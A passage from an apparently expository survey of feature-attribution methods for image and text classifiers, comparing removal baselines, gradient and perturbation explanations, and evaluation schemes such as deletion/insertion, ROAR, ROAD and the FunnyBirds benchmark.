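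RISE does give different numbers for the two classifiers, but in the opposite order to occlusion. If we add a third feature, the whiskers, which neither classifier uses, RISE gives it the average score over all masks, which is 0.75 for OR and 0.25 for AND. Each ear scores 0.25 more than the whiskers in both cases, so the two maps would look identical if each one's colours were scaled from its lowest value to its highest. When each feature has an even chance of being kept, a feature's RISE value minus the average score is always half its Banzhaf value.

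Covert and colleagues consider Shapley values the most complete of these summaries because they take account of interactions between features and divide up the whole score. However, a Shapley value can take account of an interaction without revealing it. A simple remedy is to report two numbers for each feature: the occlusion value and the rise in score when that feature alone is added to the baseline. These are 0 and 1 for OR, and 1 and 0 for AND. With two features, the Shapley value is the average of the two numbers, so it is 0.5 in both cases and hides the difference.

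### What it means to remove a feature

Covert and colleagues describe 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which output it measures, and how it summarises the results. They recombined these independent choices to make and compare more than 60 new methods. So far, only the summary has varied in the ears example.

Shapley values can distinguish OR from AND if only the method of removal changes. Suppose each ear is visible in half of all photographs, independently of the other, and that removing an ear now means averaging the score over the cases where it is visible and where it is not. With both ears removed, the average score is 0.75 for OR and 0.25 for AND. The Shapley values divide the difference between this average and the full score of 1 equally between the ears, which gives each ear 0.125 for OR and 0.375 for AND. KernelSHAP removes features in a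 similar way by default, replacing them with values drawn from a dataset.

Now suppose the two ears are always visible together or hidden together. Drawing each replacement from the dataset without regard to the visible ear would create one-eared cats, which never occur in the data. Covert and colleagues argue for averaging only over values compatible with the features still present. This is the only removal method that obeys the rules of probability for the actual data distribution, though it is hard to compute for photographs. With this method, if one ear is visible, the other must be too, so both classifiers score 1 with either ear alone, and each ear's Shapley value is 0.25 for both OR and AND.

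With this removal method, each ear would also get 0.25 if the classifier read only the left ear, because the right ear reveals whether the left one is visible. The values correctly describe what information the features carry about the output, but they do not correctly identify which pixels the classifier uses.

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, go further and reject any explanation built from artificial inputs. LIME and the usual sampled form of SHAP both fail their definition because they query the classifier on mixtures that the data distribution would not produce. Li and Ting accept that such methods describe the classifier over the whole input space, but consider that goal of limited practical use.

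Their alternative, DFAX, makes no new queries to the classifier. It takes a dataset with the classifier's predictions and scores a feature by how common its value is among inputs with the same predicted class, minus how common it is among the others. This avoids out-of-distribution inputs, but it cannot distinguish a feature the classifier uses from one that merely accompanies it. If all dogs in the dataset stand on grass and the classifier reads only the grass, the dog's pixels can still score highly. Li and Ting point out that DFAX can run on the true labels without any classifier. The objection to artificial inputs is reasonable, but finding out whether the classifier uses the dog or the grass requires some inputs where one appears without the other.

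### Where gradients and perturbations meet

A perturbation need not remove anything. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a variant called C-LIME, which adds normally distributed noise to the input numbers and fits a linear model to the scores. They proved that with enough samples it gives the same explanation as SmoothGrad with the same noise. If the noise has variance σ² and is independent for each input number, both methods approach

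value of i = covariance of the score and input i / σ²

C-LIME uses only the classifier's scores and SmoothGrad uses only its gradients, but both estimate the covariance between the perturbed input and the score, divided by the noise variance σ². For C-LIME, this is the usual formula for the slope of a fitted line. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions, which shows that the covariance equals σ² times the average derivative.

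C-LIME therefore has the same problem with saturation as SmoothGrad. In the earlier one-input example, it would also give x a value of about 0.006, although replacing x with 0 lowers the score by 1. Measuring real changes in the score solves this problem only if the changes to the input are large enough.

The theorem doesn't cover LIME as people use it on photographs, because C-LIME doesn't use superpixels, switch features on and off, give nearby samples more weight or limit the number of features. C-LIME would also be impractical for photographs. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, and a linear fit needs more samples than that to have a unique solution, while SmoothGrad needs only about 50.

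Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, added slight noise to pictures of digits. The classifier's probabilities barely changed, but the explanations changed considerably, especially for LIME and occlusion. They concluded that perturbation methods are less stable than gradient methods. Agarwal and colleagues proved, however, that the C-LIME explanations of two inputs differ by at most the distance between the inputs times the largest gradient divided by 2σ. Perturbation methods are therefore not inherently unstable, and superpixels that shift with the noise are a more likely cause of the instability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also question whether stability is always desirable, since an exact account of an unstable classifier may have to be unstable.

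Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extended the connection to eight methods. Each one finds the linear model that best matches the classifier over some set of altered inputs:

- The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME add noise to the input, and for the plain gradient the noise shrinks towards zero.
- Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the input multiply the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1, which for the gradient times the input stays close to 1.
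- LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch features on and off.

The four gradient methods match the classifier's derivatives, and the others match its scores. Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and Grad-CAM do not fit the scheme.

Han and colleagues then proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over all inputs. No matter how well a linear explanation matches the classifier on one set of altered inputs, there is another set on which the explanation's error is at least d. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the second set may be contrived and d is zero for a linear classifier.

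Their experiment is more persuasive. They explained a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a ranking is good, altering these features should barely change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the input did best. When they added noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Which methods did best thus depended on whether features were removed or changed slightly, and gradient methods were among the best in both cases.

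For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the weights of a linear classifier. The gradient does this, while the removal methods return each weight multiplied by its input. But that product is exactly how much the score falls when a feature is set to zero, so the recommendation favours measuring the score's sensitivity to a feature over measuring the effect of removing it. Their better argument is that on/off methods evaluate the classifier only at the endpoints. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so switching x off has no effect, although the function rises to 1 in between.

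### Segments and patch sizes

The explanation also depends on what counts as a feature, even when the removal method, the output and the summary are fixed. Occlusion of the OR classifier gives 1 instead of 0 if one square is large enough to cover both ears. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. That choice was based on appearance, but the size also determines which pieces of evidence are removed together.

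*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) started from RISE and varied its parts separately. The formula that turns scores into attributions, which most papers concentrate on, made little difference to the paper's measure of quality. How the image was divided into segments and whether values were given to segments or single pixels both made a significant difference. This suggests that differences between named methods may often come from their segments. The formulas are still not interchangeable, since they give different attributions even in the example of the two ears.

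In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) changed only the segments that LIME uses. Their classifier sorted scanned pages into 16 types, and they explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two standard superpixel programs, Quickshift and SLIC, with a plain grid and with boxes around the printed text. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page, and fit as the share of variation in the classifier's scores that LIME's linear model accounts for.

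| Segments | Stability | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 |

The stability figures partly reflect the number of segments, because the same number of samples gives more stable estimates when there are fewer values to estimate. When Telnoff and colleagues added a fine grid of 30 × 10 cells around the text boxes, stability fell to 0.615, below SLIC's. The fit for superpixels is more worrying, because with SLIC the linear model explained less than a quarter of the variation, so its coefficients were a poor summary of how the classifier responded to the altered pages.

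The choice of segments also affected whether LIME exposed a known shortcut. Many pages in this collection carry an identification code specific to the document type, and earlier studies found that obscuring these codes lowers classifiers' accuracy. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages, and LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important segment on 15 of them. LIME with SLIC put the code among its top five segments on only 5 of those 15 pages, and the code's average rank on the other 10 was about 39. They attribute this to superpixels that merge the small code with the surrounding background.

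The comparison starts from pages that the text boxes had flagged, so it could not find codes that only SLIC detected. Covering the code on each of the 60 pages and rerunning the classifier would show how often each version of LIME was right.

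## Scoring maps by removing pixels

Researchers can test a single map by covering a region it highlights and running the classifier again. They have turned the same idea into scores that rank explanation methods. They need a way to choose because the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Removal scores need no hand-drawn outlines and work for any method that ranks pixels. But the results depend on what replaces the removed pixels, and attempts to fix this have created new problems.

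### Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion

Pixel flipping is the earliest of these scores. According to *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), the method's inventors tried it on maps of handwritten digits. They flipped pixels between on and off, starting with the top-ranked one, and recorded the classifier score after each flip. If the classifier score falls quickly, the map ranks pixels that matter near the top.

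A pixel in a colour photograph has no opposite value. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore replaced small squares with random colours. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares one after another, which changed 15.7% of the image. They chose random colours because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

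AOPC = average over images of [sum from k = 0 to L of (original score − score after k replacements)] / (L + 1)

A steeper fall gives a larger AOPC, so higher is better.

On 5,040 photographs from each of three collections, LRP had the largest AOPC, followed by DeconvNet and then the gradient. On one collection of scenes, the gradient's order did worse than a random order. The same network's gradient maps were better for photographs from the collection it was trained on, at least for the first replacements. Samek and colleagues suggest that the derivatives are unreliable for images unlike the training data. They add that the gradient measures something other than the effect of removing pixels.

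Several members of the team had also invented LRP. They argue that the test doesn't favour LRP, because it assumes only that a good map ranks pixels by relevance and doesn't use LRP's rule for distributing the score. That is a reasonable defence against the concern that LRP's formula is built into the test, but a method can also gain an advantage by altering images in the same way as the test.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE together with the two scores that are now most common. The deletion score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed, where pixels are set to zero in order from the highest map value to the lowest. The insertion score is the area under the corresponding curve when the original pixels are restored in the same order to a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. A lower deletion score and a higher insertion score are better.

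They start insertion from a blurred image because an oval patch of pixels restored to a plain canvas would have sharp edges, and the classifier might mistake it for a balloon. They don't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. They describe the aim of deletion as "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". This is an odd aim for a test of faithfulness, since a black shape can fool a classifier without covering the evidence it uses.

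RISE did best on both scores. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE makes its maps by dimming parts of the photograph to zero, and the deletion score also sets pixels to zero. This favours RISE to some extent, although RISE also ranked first on insertion, which uses a different baseline. On VGG-16, the deletion scores of RISE (0.098) and LIME (0.101) differed by only 0.003, and the RISE score varied by about 0.0025 between runs.

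All these scores depend only on how the attribution ranks the pixels. Attributions of (0, 4, 2) and (0, 100, 1) get the same score, although the second greatly exaggerates the importance of the middle pixel. A good deletion score therefore doesn't show whether the sizes of the attributions are right.

### A small example with three baselines

The three-feature score f = 3a + b + 2c at (0, 4, 1) shows how much the baseline matters. The gradient is (3, 1, 2), so ranking by it removes the features in the order a, c, b. The gradient times the input is (0, 4, 2), which gives the order b, c, a. The table lists the score before any removal and after each one. The entries for the random noise baseline, with values between 0 and 1, are averages.

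| Baseline | Gradient's order (a, c, b) | Order of gradient times input (b, c, a) |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 6, 6, 4, 0 | 6, 2, 0, 0 |
| Add noise to the value | 6, 7.5, 8.5, 9 | 6, 6.5, 7.5, 9 |
| Replace the value with noise | 6, 7.5, 6.5, 3 | 6, 2.5, 1.5, 3 |

With zero as the baseline, the gradient does badly because the feature it ranks first, a, is already zero. Adding noise that averages 0.5 instead shifts the score by an average of 1.5 for a, 0.5 for b and 1 for c, whatever their original values were. The gradient correctly ranks the features by the size of these shifts.

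*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) states two propositions about which methods get the best possible deletion score on linear classifiers. The first is that with a baseline of zero, the best methods are gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE. This is correct, because for a linear score all four rank features by weight times input. The second is that if removal means adding noise between 0 and 1, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

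The second proposition has the wrong sign. Picard and colleagues define a lower deletion area as better, but adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the score. In the example, the gradient's order raises the score soonest and so gives the largest area, which is the worst result. The proposition would hold here if the test measured the size of the change or subtracted the noise. Adding noise is also a strange way to remove a feature, because it leaves the original value in place. In their experiments, Picard and colleagues replaced the value with noise instead, and if the example does the same, the gradient's order clearly loses the comparison.

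Their broader claim holds despite the error. If the test replaces feature i with a fixed value x′ᵢ, a linear score falls by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight. This is the Integrated Gradients attribution with baseline x′, so the choice of baseline determines which removal order is best. Suppose the three features average 0, 4 and 0 in some dataset. If the test replaces features with these averages, replacing b changes nothing and replacing c lowers the score by 2. The best order then starts with c instead of b, even though the classifier and the input are the same as before.

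### Eleven baselines on photographs

Picard and colleagues also looked for the problem in ResNet-50. They compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with 11 baselines:

- single colours: zero, the dataset's average colour, its median colour or a random colour
- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution
- the photograph's own average colour, or its own pixels shuffled nearby or across the whole image
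- versions of the photograph that scramble either the strengths or the positions of its spatial frequencies, the fine and coarse wave patterns that add up to the image

The deletion score ranked the methods very differently depending on the baseline. A researcher could therefore make a favoured method look good by choosing a suitable baseline. These rankings were just as unstable for a vision transformer.

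The insertion rankings for ResNet-50 were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues' explanation for this stability weakens it as a reason to trust insertion. They measured how unusual each altered image was by taking the distance from the network's internal representation of it to the nearest representation of a training image. They then found the steps that contributed 80% of each score. These steps mostly involved images far from the training data for insertion, and images closer to ordinary photographs for deletion.

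This follows from where each curve starts. Deletion starts from the real photograph, and most of the area under its curve accumulates before the probability collapses. Insertion starts from an image with every pixel set to the baseline, and a map scores well if the first few pixels it restores make that image one the network can classify. The insertion rankings may agree across baselines because they all measure how soon this happens. However, none of the 11 baselines was the blurred copy that Petsiuk and colleagues recommend for insertion, and a blurred photograph may be less unlike the network's training images than noise or flat colour.

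A classifier may behave differently on unnatural inputs than on real ones. According to Picard and colleagues, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that a network's response to an unnatural input depends partly on its random weights before training. Two networks could therefore produce the same outputs for every real photograph but different deletion scores for the same map.

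### Looking for a clean way to remove pixels

Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove the information in a region and keep the image close to the training data. They measured removal by how far the logits fell and closeness by the distance to the nearest training image. None of the usual baselines did both well, and those that removed information effectively also produced the most unusual images.

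When Picard and colleagues gave ResNet-50 images made entirely of baseline, it assigned a class to most of them with high confidence, so even these images were not neutral.

They therefore define an empty image by how the network responds to it. Their method searches for an image that brings all the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, so that the last layer's output depends only on its own constants. To keep the image fairly natural, the search fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and adjusts only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. The resulting images look very different from one network to another. These images removed information more effectively than the usual baselines while staying closer to the training data.

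The new baseline is a better compromise, but deletion scores computed with it may still rank methods incorrectly. The search makes the baseline image neutral as a whole, whereas a deletion test mixes pieces of it with pieces of a photograph. The baseline pieces may not be neutral on their own, and their borders with the photograph can create new patterns.

Inpainting seems a more natural solution than leaving a grey rectangle, because a generative network fills the hole with content that fits the rest of the picture. Picard and colleagues object that it may put the evidence back. Suppose that a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them. A faithful map marks the snow and the test removes it, but the inpainting model fills the hole with more snow to match the husky and the snow that remains. The class probability stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score. In another of their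 examples, one map selected pixels at random and the other in a structured way. The inpainting model rebuilt much the same picture from both, so the two maps would have received similar deletion scores.

The husky example is a good argument against using inpainting to test whether the classifier relies on the snow, but it does not rule out inpainting for other purposes. Filling a hole with content that fits the surroundings approximates the averaging over compatible values that Covert and colleagues recommend, so it measures what a region adds to the information in the rest of the picture.

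Some networks make removal easier to define. In 2022, Jain, Salman and colleagues named the distortions caused by filled-in regions "missingness bias". Picard and colleagues report that the 2022 team found that vision transformers reduce the difficulty slightly. A transformer divides the image into patches and processes them as a list, so researchers can leave a patch off the list instead of painting over it. The image is still incomplete, though, and the network may not have been trained on incomplete images. This approach also does not help with convolutional networks.

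Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) found that the ranking of six methods changed with the baseline. They kept the usual baselines but proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which made their rankings more consistent. When Picard and colleagues tried this combined score with 12 methods and 10 baselines, the rankings again depended on the baseline. They think the earlier study found more stable rankings because its baselines all removed relatively little information.

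### Retraining after removal

Another way to deal with unusual images is to train a network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that does this, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the dataset's average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on images with replaced pixels, their unfamiliarity should no longer cause errors. If its accuracy still falls sharply, the removed pixels must have contained information that the remaining ones lack.

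Retraining makes a large difference. Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from each photograph in ImageNet, the 1,000-class collection on which most of these networks train. The original ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. A network retrained on altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar appearance of the images, not from a lack of information.

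They then tested 18 attribution methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random choice of pixels on every collection and at every level, and they did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad did not improve the results, and it made them worse for the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

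Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, so positive and negative values cannot cancel. VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. They left the question of why this helped for later work.

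### Which network does ROAR test?

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the maps explain. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that a score based on a series of retrained networks mainly indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

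ROAR can give an unfaithful map a better score than a faithful one. Suppose that a classifier recognises dogs only by the grass, which gives the right answer for 90% of the photographs, although the dogs themselves would give it for all of them. A faithful map marks the grass. Removing the grass still lets a new network learn to recognise the dogs, so its accuracy reaches 100%. An unfaithful map marks the dogs, and removing them leaves a new network with only the grass, so its accuracy is 90%. The unfaithful map gets the better score because removing the pixels it marks leaves the new network less accurate.

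The experiment Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR has a similar difficulty. They created a dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the 12 uninformative features first, the worst possible order. When they removed features in this order without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until they began removing the informative features. They concluded that retraining had correctly exposed the bad ranking.

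But the features in this dataset also shared a common noise term. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. For example, if one feature is the signal plus noise and another is only the noise, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. A model that does this depends on the second feature, even though that feature alone doesn't predict the label. So the early fall in accuracy at least partly reflected the original model's real dependence on the uninformative features. The retrained model did not need them, because it could cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with each other. ROAR correctly showed that the data can be classified without the 12 features, but wrongly implied that the original model didn't depend on them.

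Redundancy is a problem even when the two models are alike, because if a photograph contains the same evidence in several places, accuracy may not fall until all of it has been removed. Hooker and colleagues therefore measured accuracy at several levels of removal, expecting a sudden drop when the last copy was removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to small photographs and found that removing pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone.

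### Information in the shape of the holes

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the holes themselves. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of the picture. A good map marks the object, and ROAR replaces it with grey. The new network can then learn that a grey patch on the left means "left". Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives this example.

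They measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by training networks on black-and-white patterns that showed only which pixels a map had selected. With one version of Integrated Gradients, these networks classified almost 80% of the test images correctly, compared with 85% for a network that saw the complete photographs, so the patterns alone contained nearly all the information needed for the task.

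This may partly explain why gradient maps looked worse than random in ROAR. A gradient map depends on the content of the picture, as a useful map should, so the pattern of holes it cuts can contain a lot of information about the class, while a random pattern contains none.

To hide the holes, Rong and colleagues fill each removed pixel from its neighbours:

pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

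When the neighbours are missing too, the computer solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise filled pixels because they fit the formula exactly. A second network trained to spot the filled pixels did much worse on these than on pixels of a fixed colour, though it still had some success.

They compared eight attribution methods by removing either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. If both tests measure the quality of a map, they should rank the methods similarly. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the classifier, the rank correlation between the two tests was −0.01, and one of the four variants of Integrated Gradients ranked last among the four in one test and first in the other. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61.

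The new filling also made retraining almost unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for a fixed colour. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the result ROAD, for "remove and debias". Scoring one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. ROAD also tests the original network, so the objection about testing a retrained one no longer applies.

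The agreement between the tests is good evidence that the shape of the holes had distorted the earlier rankings. It is weaker evidence that the new rankings are right, because two tests can agree when they share a bias. Filling removed pixels from their neighbours is also a simple form of inpainting, so it restores much of the information that scattered holes remove.

### Blurred maps and random rectangles

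Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias of this kind. They compared two ways of choosing which pixels to remove from photographs of birds without using a classifier. One chose individual pixels at random, and the other chose one random rectangle of the same area. The table gives the accuracy after retraining, so a lower number is a better ROAR score.

| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
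|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither choice contains any information about a classifier, but the rectangle scores far better. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the pixels around a small hole reveal most of what was in it, whereas a large hole can remove a bird's entire head. A method that marks compact regions will therefore beat one that marks scattered pixels, even if neither reflects anything about the classifier. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects, so they would have had this advantage.

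Song and colleagues then smoothed the maps of ordinary attribution methods very slightly and tested them again. Smoothing improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Across the unsmoothed maps, a measure of roughness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy after retraining, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. There was an earlier sign of this in the 2021 test on small photographs, where smoothing the maps of the paper's own method raised its ROAR result to about the level of Grad-CAM.

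The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. The smoothing step uses only the map, not the classifier, so it cannot add information about the classifier. If smoothing improves the score, the improvement must have another cause.

The theorem is correct, but it does not imply that every improvement of this kind is a fault in the score, because information can be present without being usable. If someone scrambled a perfect map with a known code, the scrambled map would contain just as much information, but readers would learn nothing from it. Unscrambling it would make it much more useful without adding information. Smoothing a speckled gradient map could likewise reveal a region that the speckle had hidden. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of a fault, because in their case there was nothing to reveal.

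Song and colleagues want researchers to keep using ROAR and ROAD, but advise them to report the roughness of the maps next to the scores. Comparing the highlighted regions with randomly placed regions of the same size and shape would be more direct, since it would show how much of a score comes from the regions' location and how much from their shape.

### Methods that search for the best score

If a removal score measures the quality of an explanation, we can find a good explanation by searching for the one with the best score. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask why anyone would use LIME or Shapley values instead. They point out that occlusion is the best possible method by two published measures. The first is based on whether removing the top-ranked word of a text changes the classifier's decision. The second is based on a comparison between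 the attributions and the effects of removing each word on its own, which are the occlusion values themselves.

They then built a method for a harder target. An explanation does well on it if the classifier's score falls quickly as the top-ranked words are removed (comprehensiveness) and recovers quickly as they are put back (sufficiency). Comprehensiveness is calculated the same way as AOPC. A sentence of 19 words has about 10¹⁷ possible orders, too many to try, so their search builds the order one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial orders at each step.

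On a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the search scored 0.720 on the combined measure. LIME scored 0.649, Shapley values 0.578, occlusion 0.469, the plain gradient 0.218 and a random order 0.006. The search was expected to score highest because it optimizes this measure directly. It is more surprising that LIME came so close without optimizing it.

This circularity is harmless for some purposes, such as when a developer wants to know which words to delete to change the classifier's prediction as fast as possible. The search finds those words better than LIME does, and it would be unreasonable to penalise it for being designed to do so. Fong and Vedaldi were equally open about optimising the effect of a deletion.

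A good score on one measure does not by itself show that a method is more faithful in general. Zhou and Shah note that for any explanation method, someone can devise a measure that ranks it first, such as closeness to that method's own output. A high rank therefore means little unless there is a separate reason to care about what the measure captures. RISE's lead on deletion shows that its maps predict well how blacking out pixels affects the classifier's output. The lead would be stronger evidence of general faithfulness if it persisted with baselines other than black.

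A search can also exploit weaknesses of the classifier. Zhou and Shah looked for this and found no strong evidence of it, and their explanations also did well on average on measures that the search had not used. But a search over the words of a short review has fewer ways to exploit the classifier than a search over a photograph, which can adjust thousands of pixels. The first version of the deletion mask fooled the classifier this way.

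## Testing on classifiers whose reasons are known

Removal scores are indirect because nobody knows the correct attribution for a photograph. Some researchers therefore build the images, or the classifier itself, so that they know the correct attribution in advance. They then score each explanation method against it.

Researchers have used three kinds of answer key. An object key marks where the object is. A label key marks the features that carry information about the correct class in the data. A model key marks the features that the classifier has been shown to respond to. Suppose again that the dogs in a dataset stand on grass and the classifier relies only on the grass. The object key marks the dog, the label key marks both the dog and the grass, and the model key marks only the grass. Faithfulness depends on what the classifier responds to, so only a model key tests it directly.

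A record of where the object is can stand in for a record of what the classifier uses if there is good reason to think that the classifier uses the object. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, placed circles, squares and triangles on pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Every class had the same mix of backgrounds, and the networks classified about 99% of new images correctly. They conclude that a map that marks the background is definitely wrong. The design ensures that the background carries no information about the class, but it does not quite show that the networks ignore it.

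### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, obtained a model key by experiment. Their images show computer-generated cartoon birds, each with a neutral body and five parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The part designs allow 2,592 combinations, and they picked 50 at random as the classes. They varied the lighting, viewpoint and background objects, and produced 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

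The program removes a beak by redrawing the scene without it, which avoids the damage that grey or blurred patches do. A classifier trained only on complete birds could still give unreliable outputs for a bird without a beak, because such an image is outside its training distribution. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed up to five random parts from the birds in half of the training images. When the remaining parts fitted several classes, the training labels gave those classes equal probability.

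The model key for a bird is the fall in the class logit when each part is removed on its own. To compare a map with this key, the researchers add up the attribution inside each part's outline. Some checks need a yes or no, and for these a part counts as important if it receives more than a set share of the total attribution. There are six checks:

- **Sufficient parts:** the important parts should include a set that is enough to identify the class.
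- **Preservation:** the prediction should stay the same when only the important parts remain.
- **Deletion:** the prediction should change when the important parts are gone.
- **Distraction:** the map should not mark parts or background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%.
- **Single deletion:** the map should rank the five parts in the same order as the model key does.
- **Target sensitivity:** for two other classes that each share two different parts with the bird, the map for each class should favour that class's parts.

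The sufficient-parts check uses a label key. An accurate network must rely on some sufficient set of parts, but a map gets a perfect score for any such set, even one this network doesn't use. The other five checks depend on how the network responds.

Single deletion comes closest to measuring whether the attributions are correct. Its score is 0.5 plus half the average rank correlation, so 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. In November 2026, Myana and colleagues added scores for SmoothGrad and for their own method, ERIG, a version of Integrated Gradients that dampens spikes in the gradient. They used the three networks that Hesse and colleagues had supplied. The table combines the two sets of results.

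| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ERIG | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

RISE uses only perturbations and SmoothGrad uses only gradients, yet their scores are almost the same on all three networks. The scores vary far more between networks than between the two methods. These results give no reason to prefer one family of methods over the other. Very small differences mean little, since retraining a network changed the single-deletion score by up to 0.03. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) reproduced the RISE scores to within 0.005 on every network.

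The scores for ResNet-50 are poor. ERIG's 0.61 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.22, although the network classifies almost every bird correctly. Hesse and colleagues suggest that existing methods find the important areas but cannot reliably rank them, or that one number per part is too simple to describe the network. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches, so its explanation comes directly from its own computation, but it scored only 0.76.

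The methods did better on other checks. Integrated Gradients scored 0.98 for target sensitivity on ResNet-50, but only 0.86 when the researchers discarded the signs of the attributions. Negative values evidently help show which parts belong to a different class. Grad-CAM scored 0.48 on the transformer, about what guessing would give. LIME matched Integrated Gradients fairly closely on the checks that need only a yes or no. Hesse and colleagues treated LIME's output as a yes-or-no map, which has no part importances to rank, even though LIME's linear fit produces a coefficient for each superpixel. Its published scores of zero for single deletion and target sensitivity therefore do not mean that it failed those checks.

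The model key consists of occlusion values for the parts, so occlusion with the same clean removal would get a perfect single-deletion score by definition. Two parts that are each enough to identify a bird may both count as unimportant, like the ears of the OR classifier. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the key assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately.

### The key depends on the intervention

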